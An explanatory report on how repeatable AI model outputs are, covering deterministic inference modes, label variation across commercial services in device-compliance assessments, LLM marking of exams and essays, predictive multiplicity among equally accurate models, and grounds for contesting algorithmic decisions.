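Saying that a system "gives the same output" leaves open what may change between the two runs. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, give a precise definition. They first fix the configuration, which includes the weights, the number format, and any hardware or software that can affect the values. For each request r, they then record the sequence of scores and tokens that the system produces, called view(r). The system is deterministic if, for any two requests r₁ and r₂ in any two runs,

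same prompt and same initial sampler state ⇒ view(r₁) ≼ view(r₂) or view(r₂) ≼ view(r₁)

where ≼ means "is identical to the beginning of". The definition allows for one run stopping earlier than the other, but wherever both have produced a token, the tokens and every bit of the scores must match. The sampler state includes the position in the sequence of random numbers, so a system can choose words at random and still be deterministic.

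Qin and colleagues tested the deterministic modes of vLLM and SGLang, two widely used programs for running language models. They ran each program with two versions of the routine that relates a token to earlier text. On Llama 3.1 8B, the scores from three of the four combinations matched in all 784 comparisons. Scores from the fourth, SGLang with the Triton routine, also matched when only the batch or the division of the prompt varied. But in only 3 of 384 comparisons did the scores it calculated while generating a text match those it calculated when given the same text as input.

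On Gemma 3 4B, every combination failed some tests of every kind. The table shows how many comparisons matched.

| What differed between the runs | Comparisons | vLLM, FlashAttention | vLLM, Triton | SGLang, FlashAttention | SGLang, Triton |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The other requests in the batch | 296 | 193 | 242 | 206 | 256 |
| How the software divided a long prompt | 90 | 0 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
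| Whether the model was writing the text or reading it | 384 | 5 | 192 | 5 | 3 |
| Whether the software reused stored results | 14 | 11 | 13 | 10 | 9 |

These failures are less alarming than they look, because a mismatch in one bit of one score counts as a failure, and most such mismatches would not change a word of the output. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* also describes the mode as a beta feature and lists the models on which its developers have checked it, which include Llama 3.1 but not Gemma 3. Still, someone who tested a "deterministic" mode on one model could easily overestimate how reliable it is on another.

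Differences of this kind can change the text a model produces. With vLLM's batch-invariant mode on, Suzuki lowered the limit on how much prompt text the system processes in one step. No outputs changed when the system handled one item at a time, but between 114 and 122 of 776 changed when it handled eight at a time.

Qin and colleagues built their own system, Vosti, which chooses its routines in advance and never changes them for the batch. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. They also wrote a computer-checked proof that it meets the definition, assuming that the GPU and its compiler behave as expected. Vosti writes text 1.36 to 3.19 times as fast as vLLM's deterministic mode but is slower than the ordinary modes of either program. Its guarantee no longer holds if the hardware or software version changes.

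### What a customer can control

Customers of commercial services are losing control of temperature, the most familiar setting for limiting random variation in a model's answers. In October 2026, Suzuki requested a temperature of zero from seven models, each through two access routes. Eight of the 14 combinations rejected the setting. The four from Google accepted it, but according to Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, the service ignores any value the customer sets. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 ran at temperature zero, and its outputs still varied.

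Google Cloud's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.7 Flash* recommends instead controlling determinism by adjusting the amount of reasoning and fixing the answer format. Suzuki's requests already specified a format. Reducing the reasoning to its lowest setting made the model's verdict vary on more prompts in seven of the eight combinations that allowed this, including at least three of Google's four.

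Fixing the seed helps only to a limited extent. OpenAI describes the results as "mostly deterministic" and provides a "fingerprint", a code that changes when the company updates its system. Microsoft, which sells access to the same models, warns that answers can vary even when the seed and fingerprint are the same. A user's post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, reports that OpenAI is phasing the seed setting out of its older interface and has not included it in the newer one.

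A customer can choose which company's service to use to access a model. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave varying outputs for 31 of Suzuki's 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service but for only two through Amazon's. The customer can also specify an exact model version, keep the date out of the prompt, and save each request with its answer. None of these steps controls the batch, the hardware or the provider's updates.

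Repeating a request shows how much the answers vary, but ruling out variation takes many repetitions. If each run had a 45% chance of differing from the usual answer, five runs would still all give the usual answer about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). A lender that needs to reproduce an answer exactly next year would do better to run an open-weight model on its own machines, where it can keep the software unchanged and use the same type of GPU for as long as that type is available.

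## How repeatable automated assessments are in practice

When a language model assesses the same work more than once, the wording of its answer usually changes and its verdict sometimes does. How often the verdict changes depends heavily on the task. In one study, a model gave the same mark in every run to about nine in ten short physics answers, but to only about one in ten essays.

### Fourteen commercial services

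In October 2026, Suzuki sent commercial models 70 requests, each asking whether the public documents for a blood glucose meter showed that it met one requirement from American guidance. The documents in a request ran from 12,000 to about 500,000 characters. The model had to label the requirement "Satisfied", "Not satisfied" or "Cannot determine", give a reason and quote its evidence. Suzuki tested seven models, each through two access routes, and sent every request five times on each of two days. Twelve of the 14 combinations of model and access route changed their label for at least one request.

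The table shows the number of requests, out of 70, on which something changed. The first figure in each cell is for the developer's own interface, and the second is for a cloud platform run by Microsoft, Amazon or Google.

| Model | Label, ten runs over two days | Label, five runs on first day | Cited passages, first day | Any part of the output, first day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 9 / 11 | 6 / 10 | 11 / 15 | 70 / 70 |
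| GPT-6 Luna | 22 / 27 | 14 / 18 | 20 / 25 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14 / 14 | 11 / 10 | 23 / 28 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 16 / 19 | 13 / 14 | 42 / 42 | 70 / 70 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 11 / 1 | 31 / 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 / 2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 14 / 11 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0 / 2 | 0 / 1 | 3 / 3 | 52 / 61 |

These counts can only rise with more runs. A company that files a single answer might care more about the chance that another run would give a different label. On the first day, this chance was about 8% for Claude Opus 5.5 on either route, 5% or 8% for GPT-6 Astra depending on the route, and 10% or 14% for GPT-6 Luna.

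Most of the changes in label were about whether the documents settled the question. In the first day's results, the label changed in 101 cases across all 14 combinations, and in 81 of them at least one run had answered "Cannot determine". The other 20 include reversals between "Satisfied" and "Not satisfied", and some runs in which a GPT model never produced a usable answer. A change to "Cannot determine" is milder than a reversal, but it could still send a company looking for evidence it had already supplied.

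The cited evidence changed more often than the label. Through Anthropic's own service, Claude Haiku 5.5 gave the same label in all five runs for 57 requests, but the passages it cited varied between runs for 30 of those. This isn't necessarily a fault, since several passages may support the same answer. But an expert who checks the quoted evidence could be checking different passages from those a colleague would see after another run.

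Long files seem to have made the labels less stable. Suzuki also sent 49 shorter requests, each containing only six passages that a search program had selected as relevant. Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on four of these through one route and two through the other, and GPT-6 Luna changed its label on seven through each route. Both models changed their labels on a smaller share of requests than with whole documents, although the wording still changed on every request.

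Suzuki did not measure whether the labels were correct, so the Gemini models' more consistent labels could still be wrong. The figures also don't compare the models' repeatability fairly, because the models accepted different settings.

### An open model and a deterministic pipeline

With a model whose weights are public, Suzuki could change one setting and keep everything else the same. When eight programs sent requests to Gemma 4 31B at once, the label changed on five of the 70 requests and the cited passages on eight with the ordinary routines, while batch-invariant routines kept every output identical. Another open model, Qwen3-32B, could handle 57 of the requests. With the ordinary routines, its label changed on four of these and its cited passages on 24, and the batch-invariant routines again kept every output identical.

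Both models always picked the likeliest next word, which rules out deliberate randomness, but rounding differences alone changed the verdict on about 7% of requests.

Before the model starts, an assessment system also has to read scanned pages, split the documents into passages, convert each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and search for the relevant passages. Suzuki's own system is deterministic at each of these stages and records a digital fingerprint after each one.

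The fingerprints for 337 documents about glucose meters matched at every stage, even when Suzuki interrupted and restarted the process, changed the order of the documents, or processed up to 16 at a time. Four runs on 85 documents about infusion pumps also gave identical results.

Suzuki then let one stage at a time run as it ordinarily would. When the software that reads scanned pages ran without batch-invariant routines, the text it extracted changed for 13 of 42 scanned documents. The same change to the conversion stage altered the numbers for nearly all 337 documents. In a separate test, rebuilding an index from the same data in Elasticsearch, a widely used search program, changed the top passages for three of 33 queries. A lender using a deterministic language model could therefore still get a different recommendation because the system read a scanned payslip differently.

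Suzuki works for GFLOPS, the company that built and sells this system, and is the inventor on a provisional patent application that covers it. Nobody outside the company has reproduced the results. The findings about commercial models are easier for outsiders to check, since any customer can send the same request twice. Suzuki did not measure the system's accuracy. The system answered "Cannot determine" in 356 of its 776 assessments of glucose meters, and the study doesn't show how often an expert would have found the answer in the documents.

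### Short answers and essays

Studies of marking can compare a model's marks with human marks and with its own earlier marks. Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, tested five models on several kinds of physics work at Durham University. They measured repeatability with one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2, at temperature zero.

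The short questions came from school exams and textbooks and were mostly worth one or two marks. An older model, GPT-3.5, had written the 1,151 answers, some right and some wrong. DeepSeek marked each answer five times without a solution, five times with the official solution, and five times with a deliberately false one, in which a sign might be flipped or a number multiplied by ten.

| What the model was given | Answers with the same mark in all five runs | Average error, as a share of the marks available |
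|---|---|---|
| No solution | 89.4% | 18.5% |
| The official solution | 93.4% | 11.2% |
| A false solution | 89.5% | 36.9% |

The marks were as repeatable with the false solution as with no solution, but about twice as far from the human marks. A university that checked only repeatability would not have noticed that it had supplied a false solution.

Without a solution, 123 answers received varying marks. For 100 of them, the marks varied by one, which on a one-mark question is the difference between right and wrong.

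DeepSeek also marked each of 60 essay scripts six times. Each script contained five essays of about 300 words. No script received the same total in all six runs, but this exaggerates the contrast with the short questions, because a total can change if any one of its five marks does. About 10% of individual essays received the same mark every time. Part of the remaining gap comes from the marking scale, since an essay marked out of 20 has 21 possible results and a one-mark question has only two.

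The totals for a script typically had a standard deviation of about 3 marks out of 100, and some varied by as much as 15. If a script's marks followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3 and averaged two marks above a grade boundary, a single run would put it below the boundary about a quarter of the time.

DeepSeek was more consistent in how it ranked the scripts. The rank correlation between its own runs (0 means two rankings are unrelated) was 0.82 without marking guidance and 0.85 with it. Its correlation with the average of the human markers was 0.15 without guidance and −0.03 with it. The other four models matched the human ranking no better. This seems to be strong evidence that language models can't judge essays, provided the human ranking is a good one.

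### How closely human markers agree

Five people with experience of the Durham course had marked every script, but the average rank correlation between pairs of markers was only 0.05, so there was no settled human ranking for a model to match. The scripts may also have been too alike to rank. An essay script near the bottom of the range averaged 12.2 out of 20 per essay across the five markers, and one near the top averaged 14.2.

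Two of the human markers typically differed by 6.8 marks out of 100 on the same script. Two runs of DeepSeek would differ by between 3 and 4 on average, if its marks followed a bell curve. This comparison favours the model, because it compares one marker's consistency with the agreement between different people. The differences between models were much larger. Without guidance, Grok 4.1's marks were on average 9.6 away from the human average and Gemini 3 Pro's were 25.1 away, so a university could alter its marks far more by changing models than by running the same model again.

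Human markers agreed better on computer-science exams, where they had detailed rubrics. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026), in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, used two exams that pairs of graders had marked independently. On one, taken by 570 students, the two graders' totals differed by an average of 2.61 marks out of 35. On the other, taken by 1,038 students, they differed by 5.13 out of about 65. Both gaps are 7% to 8% of the available marks. The gap also depended a good deal on which pair of graders a student happened to get. On the smaller exam, one pair typically differed by 0.85 marks and another by 3.55.

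The best model on the smaller exam, Gemini 3 Flash, differed from the two graders' mean mark by 1.64 on average. That isn't directly comparable with 2.61, because averaging the graders' marks cancels some of their individual errors. Habibullah and colleagues therefore also compared the model with each grader separately. It differed from each by about half a mark less, on average, than the two graders differed from each other.

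This is good evidence that a model's marks can agree with those of a team of graders on a well-specified exam. It does not show that the model's marks were more correct, since they were compared only with the graders' own marks.

### What the marking rules leave open

Some disagreement comes from the grading rules rather than the markers. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) gave three Thai bar examiners and 26 language models the same 15 essay answers, along with the official grading rules and a model answer. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the examiners scored 0.36 and a panel of three leading models scored 0.77.

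The gap came from one question. On the ten answers to the other two questions, the examiners and the models both scored 0.75. In three of the five remaining answers, the candidate had reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the law. The rules give 0 or 1 mark out of 10 for a right conclusion with "unusable" reasoning and 7 or 8 for one with "good" reasoning, but they don't specify how to treat a missing citation. One examiner gave these three answers 1, 1 and 2, while the other two gave them between 6 and 8.

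Twenty-two of the 26 models gave these answers average marks close to those of the more generous examiners, and none consistently took the strict view. Replacing the examiners with models would have made the marks more consistent, but only by favouring the candidates on a question the rules leave open. The Bar Council could get the same consistency by deciding how many marks to deduct for a missing citation and telling its examiners. The size of the gap is uncertain because there were only 15 answers, but its source is fairly clear.

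The same study shows that a marker can look consistent because it uses few distinct marks. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5. Using only two marks leaves little room for inconsistency, but it also means the marker cannot separate a fair answer from a slightly better one.

Instructions to the model can matter even more than the rubric. Habibullah and colleagues added three sentences telling the model that it was a harsh teaching assistant and should award the minimum defensible score for flawed work and never give partial credit for a task that did not run correctly. On the smaller exam, this raised the average error of 14 of 17 open models to more than 8 marks out of 35. Llama-3.1-8B gave all 570 students zero, so its marks would have been perfectly repeatable but did not distinguish between students.

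The harsh instruction affected the strongest commercial models less. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 marks on the smaller exam and hardly changed on the larger one. On the larger exam, the instruction made seven of the 17 open models more accurate, because they had been marking too generously and the added harshness partly offset this.

Repeatability did not carry over between the exams either. Habibullah and colleagues conclude that a model that is deterministic at temperature zero on one exam may not be on another, so a university has to test the model on the exam it will mark, with the instructions it will use.

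Training on human marks made the models much less sensitive to instructions. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 answers from the two exams, each paired with the average of its two graders' marks. Afterwards, harsh instructions changed the models' average error by no more than 0.32 marks. Only institutions that already have a large stock of carefully marked work can do this.

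### Repeated runs and referral

Repeating a test on another day is a cheap precaution. For each request, Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same label in all five runs on each of Suzuki's two days, but the label changed between days for one or two requests, depending on the route. A company that tested on only one day would have concluded that the labels were perfectly stable. All of Suzuki's commercial tests cost about $1,291 at list prices, so a company could easily afford to test the one service it uses.

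A report of such a test should include the number of runs, the access route and how often the cited evidence changed. The number of runs matters because Claude Opus 5.5 changed its label on 11 requests in five runs and on 14 in ten runs through the same route. For numerical marks, the spread for each piece of work is more useful than the class average, which can stay the same while individual students' marks rise and fall.

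An institution can then send unstable cases to a person. Yeadon and colleagues tested a version of this that used disagreement among five models instead of repeated runs of one. On the short questions, they averaged the models' marks and ranked the answers by how much the marks differed. The 20% of answers with the most disagreement accounted for 59% of the total error. Sending those to people would have left answers with an average error of 6.5% of the available marks, compared with 12.7% for the whole set.

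The method works when a question has one right answer, because models that disagree can't all be correct. It worked less well on longer university exam questions. On graphs that students and models made for a laboratory course, it did no better than choosing work at random, and on the essays it did worse. A lender could therefore expect disagreement to be a better warning when models read an income from a payslip than when they judge an applicant overall.

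Referral also misses mistakes that every model makes. Without a solution to consult, all five models gave full marks to 13 short answers that the human markers had given zero. Most of those answers looked plausible and had sensible units but the wrong number. Repeated runs of a single model would probably miss more mistakes of this kind, since no other model could disagree with it.

For essays, Yeadon and colleagues conclude that people should either mark all the work or moderate the marks afterwards. They also recommend finding out whether human markers agree on a task before asking whether a model can do it. Giving the five models example essays with human marks reduced the average error of their combined marks from 13.4 to 3.2 out of 100, which is less than the typical difference between two human markers. The models had learned roughly where marks usually fall, but their ranking of the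 scripts was still almost unrelated to the human one.

### What regulators accept

Yeadon and colleagues, citing the 2024 principles of England's exam regulator, Ofqual, report that using AI as the only means of awarding marks does not comply with current regulations, however consistent the AI is. They favour giving models a supporting role, such as preliminary or second marking, with people responsible for longer and more important judgements.

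The EU's AI Act classifies systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk. Suzuki notes that it also requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. In 2026, the FDA and its Japanese counterpart, the PMDA, published papers that include reproducibility across repeated runs among the properties to evaluate in medical devices that use generative AI. The FDA's paper is for discussion and the PMDA's is a draft, so neither is binding yet.

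Regulators who ask for consistency will have to decide how much variation to allow. An 8% chance that a second run changes the label could be lower than the rate at which two qualified people would disagree, though it may sound too high for a medical device. Suzuki's study can't show whether it is lower, because no human experts assessed the same documents.

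## Equally accurate models that disagree, and grounds for overturning a decision

A lender's credit model that is trained once and left unchanged can give an applicant the same estimate each time she applies, but the estimate can still be arbitrary because training usually involves chance, for example in a neural network's starting values. A different random seed might have produced an equally accurate model that approves some of the people this one refuses. Researchers use the term "predictive multiplicity" for disagreement about individual cases among models of equal overall accuracy. A refused applicant may want to know whether the seed decided her case, and whether that entitles her to a different decision.

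### Measuring the disagreement

Suppose a lender uses model A and has two equally accurate alternatives, B and C. Out of 100 applicants, B gives a different decision from A for five, and C does so for five others. The table gives three measures of this disagreement. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues, 2026) credits two of them, ambiguity and discrepancy, to a 2020 paper by Charles Marx and colleagues.

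| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | Applicants about whom at least two of the models disagree | 10% |
| Discrepancy | The most decisions that would change if the lender replaced A with one alternative | 5% |
| Pairwise agreement | The chance that two of the models, picked at random, agree about a random applicant | 93.3% |

Ambiguity cannot fall as researchers add models, so it is hard to interpret unless the number of models is also reported. Pairwise agreement can also be calculated for one person. If six of ten models refuse an applicant and four approve her, 21 of the 45 possible pairs give her the same decision, or 47%. That is close to the minimum for ten models, 44%, which occurs when they split five to five.

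Equal accuracy does not guarantee much agreement. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, proved a lower limit. If K models are wrong about a case μ times on average, and μ is a whole number, then

average pairwise agreement ≥ 1 − μ(K − μ) / [K(K − 1)/2]

Ten models that are each wrong about 30% of cases have a μ of 3, meaning that an average of three models are wrong about each case. If exactly three are wrong about every case, 21 of the 45 pairs of models disagree each time, so two models agree only 53% of the time on average. If all ten are wrong about the same 30% of cases, they always agree.

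The number of equally good models is also a poor guide to how much they disagree. Apicella and colleagues trained groups of 100 networks on five data sets, varying one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often left fewer networks close to the best one than varying the order of the training data did, but those networks disagreed more about individual cases.

### Prisoners and patients

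Prisons in Catalonia have used a system called RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. Singh and Castillo used records of about 17,500 releases to build new point scores for the same task, and collected 78 that were about equally accurate and treated demographic groups about equally well. They tested these on the 1,881 people released in 2019. Although the scores used quite different weights, two picked at random gave the same prediction for a random person 91% of the time, and nearly 70% of people got the same prediction from all 78.

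That leaves over 30% of people, or more than 560, whose prediction depended on which score the prison used. Most were close to the threshold. Singh and Castillo propose giving each person the lowest risk that any score assigns, on the legal principle that doubt should favour the defendant.

| Method | Accuracy | Non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | Reoffenders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi as used now | 71.5% | 5.2% | 84.3% |
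| One new score (average of ten) | 64.6% | 43.0% | 17.0% |
| Lowest risk from 78 new scores | 71.2% | 27.8% | 31.1% |

The lowest-risk rule has much higher overall accuracy than a single new score, mostly because it is more lenient and 71% of the people in the test did not reoffend. If reoffenders and non-reoffenders count equally, accuracy rises only from 70.0% to 70.6%. The rule's results also depend on how many scores the prison collects, because adding another can lower a person's risk but never raise it. A prison that adopted the rule would therefore have to justify stopping at 78 scores.

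Results in medicine vary more. For *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025), Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues trained 1,500 networks to classify medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the random starting weights of their last layer. At least two of the 50 networks disagreed on 1.2% of the images in one group that identified blood cells, and on 50% in one that classified breast ultrasounds. The ultrasound networks were trained on only 546 images, compared with almost 12,000 for the blood cell networks, and made far more mistakes.

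Hospitals would normally pick the network that scores best on a validation set, a group of cases held back for this purpose. Lockfisch and colleagues found that this score poorly predicted performance on the final test. With their main statistical method, they could show only two of the 1,000 networks in the main experiment to be worse than the best in their group. But that method is conservative, and when they compared networks image by image on one set of abdominal scans, only 12% of the alternatives were statistically indistinguishable from the best. A hospital could therefore have had better reasons for its choice than the main result suggests.

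Larger networks disagreed less when they were also more accurate. On ultrasounds, a larger version raised average accuracy from 84.7% to 89.1%, and the share of images on which all 50 networks agreed rose by 12.8 percentage points. On chest X-rays, the larger version was no more accurate and agreement hardly changed.

A hospital could also run several networks and send a case to a doctor whenever they disagree. This generally made the remaining predictions more accurate and more stable, but it could not catch X-rays that every network misread. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026) tested a similar arrangement with language models in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*. The arrangement let through far fewer unchecked mistakes than a single model, but referred moderately more cases.

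### Whether the choice of model changes human decisions

When a person makes the final decision, disagreement between models might not affect it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the 2022 admissions round of a selective American university. Two models predicted whether the university would admit an applicant, one trained on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. They were about equally accurate, but they placed 73.2% of the 19,545 applicants in different tenths of the ranking. Beside each application, admissions officers saw a score from 1 to 10 from one of the two models, chosen at random.

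The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. Showing the higher of the two scores raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so the result is compatible with no effect. The effect did not grow steadily with the gap between the scores. In one group of 251 applicants whose two scores were five points apart, the university admitted 4.7% of those shown with the lower score and none of those shown with the higher one, a difference that is probably due to chance.

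Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which score they saw. This is less reassuring than it sounds because the university admitted so few people. Among the applicants the models disagreed about, it admitted about 4.0% of those shown with the lower score. The 95% confidence interval for the increase in admission rate from showing the higher score extends to roughly 1.1 percentage points, so the experiment does not rule out that the higher score raised an applicant's chance by over a quarter.

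The experiment also doesn't show why the effect was small. The officers may have paid little attention to the scores, or used them but ignored small differences. They also had essays and recommendation letters, and the university told them to treat the score as a rough signal. By contrast, the intensive-care doctors in the earlier prescribing experiment changed their doses substantially in response to a model's suggestions. When a lender automatically refuses everyone below 0.50, no person is there to soften the effect of choosing one model over another.

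### Whether an arbitrary refusal wrongs anyone

The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision is not in itself morally wrong, but becomes so if the person affected has some other right that makes arbitrariness matter. A lender that refuses an applicant because of a random seed has treated her no worse than one that ran out of money the day before she applied, and she can try elsewhere. Creel and Hellman worry more about the same arbitrary exclusion repeated across many institutions.

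Suppose an applicant tries ten lenders, and 60% of equally good models would refuse her. If each lender trained its own model and the models were independent, the chance that all ten would refuse her would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. If all ten used the same model, chosen at random, it would be 60%. She would be refused six times on average in either case, but a shared model makes it much more likely that she can't borrow from anyone. Real lenders fall somewhere in between, because they train on similar records.

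This argument makes some remedies for multiplicity look worse. If every lender trained the same ten models and followed the majority, no lender's decision would depend on one seed, but they would all refuse the same applicants. Greater consistency within each lender could therefore leave more people refused by every lender, because an applicant refused by one would lose the chance of being accepted by another.

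The argument is less reassuring for people who cannot go elsewhere, such as a prisoner in Catalonia, who cannot ask another prison service for a second estimate. Lockfisch and colleagues suggest that patients, too, arguably have the kind of right that Creel and Hellman allow for, since medicine owes them consistent treatment based on evidence. Informed consent is also harder for patients to give if a different random seed would have changed the reason for their treatment.

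### Errors somewhere near the applicant

An arbitrary refusal may be mistaken even if it wrongs nobody, and the lender may then have reason to reverse it. In *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) ask what evidence should persuade a lender by its own standards. A lender wants to approve people who will repay, but it cannot know who will, so it approves people whose facts make repayment likely enough. A refusal is therefore wrong on the evidence if the true chance of repayment for people with the applicant's real facts is above the lender's threshold.

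Many researchers hope that applicants can expose such mistakes by comparing an explanation with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that, even when the common sense is correct, such a comparison shows only that the model is wrong somewhere near the applicant's case. Their proof uses an imaginary world in which the only relevant fact about an applicant is a number, x, which equals the true chance of repaying. The model's estimate is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x when x is 0.5 or above. The table shows four applicants in this world, with a threshold of 0.50.

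| True chance of repaying (x) | Model's estimate | Model's decision | Right decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Approve | Refuse |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.65 | 0.70 | Approve | Approve |

In a counterfactual explanation, the lender might tell the first applicant that it would have approved her at 0.26. She could rightly object that people this similar should get the same decision. But the mistake is the approval at 0.26, so correcting it would not get her a loan.

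The third applicant could use LIME, which fits a straight line to the model's estimates near her case. The line slopes down, although a higher x actually makes repayment more likely. The model's estimates there are therefore wrong, even though it decides every case near hers correctly.

Freiesleben and colleagues found a similar conflict in a model they trained on German credit records. It rejected an application for 1,344 marks but would have approved the same person for 1,382. The model was a deliberately overgrown decision tree with 68% accuracy, while approving everybody would have given 70%. Oddities like this should be rarer in a model that a lender would use.

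They make the same claim about anchors, which are rules under which a model's decision almost always stays the same. For example, among people similar to the applicant, a model might refuse nearly everyone who wants a loan for more than 31 months, whatever their other characteristics. The applicant might believe that people with ample savings should get such loans. If she is right, and enough of the people similar to her have ample savings and want such loans, the model must have wrongly refused some of them.

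This part of the argument is weaker. In the imaginary case offered as proof, the common-sense rule covers some of the applicant's neighbours but not the applicant. If ample savings were enough for approval and she had them, refusing her would be wrong, and she would not need an anchor to show it. But such rules are seldom that reliable, because large debts can outweigh savings.

The rule that similar people should be treated similarly has a limit too, since any threshold separates some nearly identical applicants. The rule is least reliable near the threshold, where applicants are also most likely to receive a counterfactual showing that a tiny change would have reversed the decision.

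### Six refusals and four approvals

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that they think can justify reversing a decision. The first is predictive multiplicity. Suppose the lender trains ten equally good models, of which six refuse the applicant and four approve her. There is a right answer for someone with her facts, though nobody knows it. If it is to refuse, the four approving models are wrong, and a model drawn at random has a 0.4 chance of being wrong about her. If it is to approve, the chance is 0.6. In either case,

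chance that a randomly drawn model is wrong about her ≥ the smaller of the two shares = 0.4

The bound assumes that the lender's file on her is correct and that its model was a random draw, with no good reason to prefer it to the others. Ten models also give only a rough estimate, which tends to be too low. If all the possible models were split evenly, the smaller share would be 0.5, but samples of ten would give 0.38 on average.

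A bigger difficulty is that the bound applies to the random choice of a model, and the lender has already chosen one. The bound therefore does not mean that her refusal has a 40% chance of being wrong. Her refusal is either correct or a mistake, and the theorem doesn't give the probability of each. If the majority of equally good models is usually right, the six refusals make it more likely that the lender was right. Somebody refused by the lender's model but approved by six of the ten would have a better complaint, yet the bound for both people is 0.4.

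It is therefore hard to see why multiplicity should rank so far above a counterfactual that conflicts with common sense. When two people deserve the same decision and get different ones, exactly one decision is wrong, and nobody knows which. The same is true when models disagree about one person. Multiplicity does have the advantage of concerning her own file and not relying on a rule of thumb.

The estimates behind the split matter too. If six models put her chance of repaying at 0.48 and four put it at 0.52, they nearly agree, and the lender loses little by getting such a close case wrong. If six put it at 0.30 and four at 0.80, the lender can't tell from the models whether she is likely to repay and ought to find out more. The bound is 0.4 in both cases, so a lender that reports the split should also report the estimates.

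If all ten models refuse her, the bound falls to zero, but this does not prove that the lender was right, because all ten might have relied on a stranger's default recorded in her file by mistake.

### Wrong facts and missing facts

The second kind of evidence, wrong input data, makes a stronger case. Suppose the applicant proves that the default on her record belongs to somebody else, and the model approves her once a clerk removes it. If the model is right about people with her corrected record, the refusal was a mistake. That is a strong assumption, but a lender would find it awkward to deny, since it would have to admit that it does not trust the model it uses to refuse people.

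To make this case, she needs to see the data the lender holds about her and test the model on corrected values. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend letting applicants do both, and argue that European data protection law may already entitle people to do so.

The lender might reply that its model is accurate overall without being right about everyone. This seems fair, and it has to be true if equally accurate models disagree. The applicant can still ask the lender to decide her corrected case the way it decides other people's, which doesn't require a perfect model.

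The third kind of evidence is a relevant fact missing from the model's input. If a university's software flags a student for cheating, the student can produce handwritten notes and earlier drafts. The flag may have been reasonable given the data the software had, but the new evidence can still justify overturning it. A loan applicant might also show that she has signed a contract for a better-paid job.

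Freiesleben and colleagues support this with a theorem that decisions based on more facts are wrong no more often on average, provided the probabilities are correct in both cases. As a claim about the number of mistakes, this holds for a threshold of 0.50 but not for every threshold. Suppose a lender approves only people whose chance of repaying is above 0.80, and 100 applicants each have a chance of 0.81. The lender approves all of them and can expect 19 defaults. Then a new fact divides them into 50 people at 0.79 and 50 at 0.83. The lender now refuses the first 50, of whom about 40 would have repaid, and can expect eight or nine defaults among the rest, for a total of about 48 mistakes instead of 19.

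The extra information is still worth having. A lender with a threshold of 0.80 presumably considers a default four times as bad as refusing someone who would have repaid. If defaults are given four times the weight, the weighted total of the lender's mistakes falls slightly, from 76 to 73.5. The theorem should therefore use this weighted total instead of the number of mistakes.

In practice, the lender has no model for the new job contract, so a person has to judge how much it matters, and people who adjust a good model's predictions often make them worse. Applicants will mostly submit facts that help them, but the theorem assumes that the lender learns the new fact about everyone. A lender could reasonably require documents and ask follow-up questions. It has the most reason to consider such facts when its model is inaccurate or its estimates for the applicant vary widely.

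### What a counterfactual can still do

In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) partly defend counterfactuals by distinguishing evidence that is enough to reverse a decision from evidence that is enough to make the lender review it. An error near the applicant's case may not justify giving her the loan, but it could justify asking a person to look at her file. Much of Freiesleben and colleagues' negative argument is compatible with this, because they require enough evidence to reverse the decision.

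A counterfactual can give stronger grounds for overturning a decision when it reveals discrimination. An applicant who would have earned an interview if their file had listed their race as white has a serious complaint, whether or not the prediction was accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues set such ethical objections aside, so their theorems don't count against this use of counterfactuals.

However, someone has to test the right counterfactual. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if only her race or only her sex were different, but accept her if both were. With five protected characteristics, there are 31 combinations to check, even if each characteristic has only one alternative value. The employer also has an interest in reporting a harmless counterfactual, such as that she would have been accepted with another year of experience.

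Counterfactuals can also help people find overruling facts. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and the explanation is that it would not have predicted this if he ate meat. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern generally makes sense. But he has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. He can tell from the counterfactual which part of his medical history to mention, but only if he knows enough medicine to see the connection.

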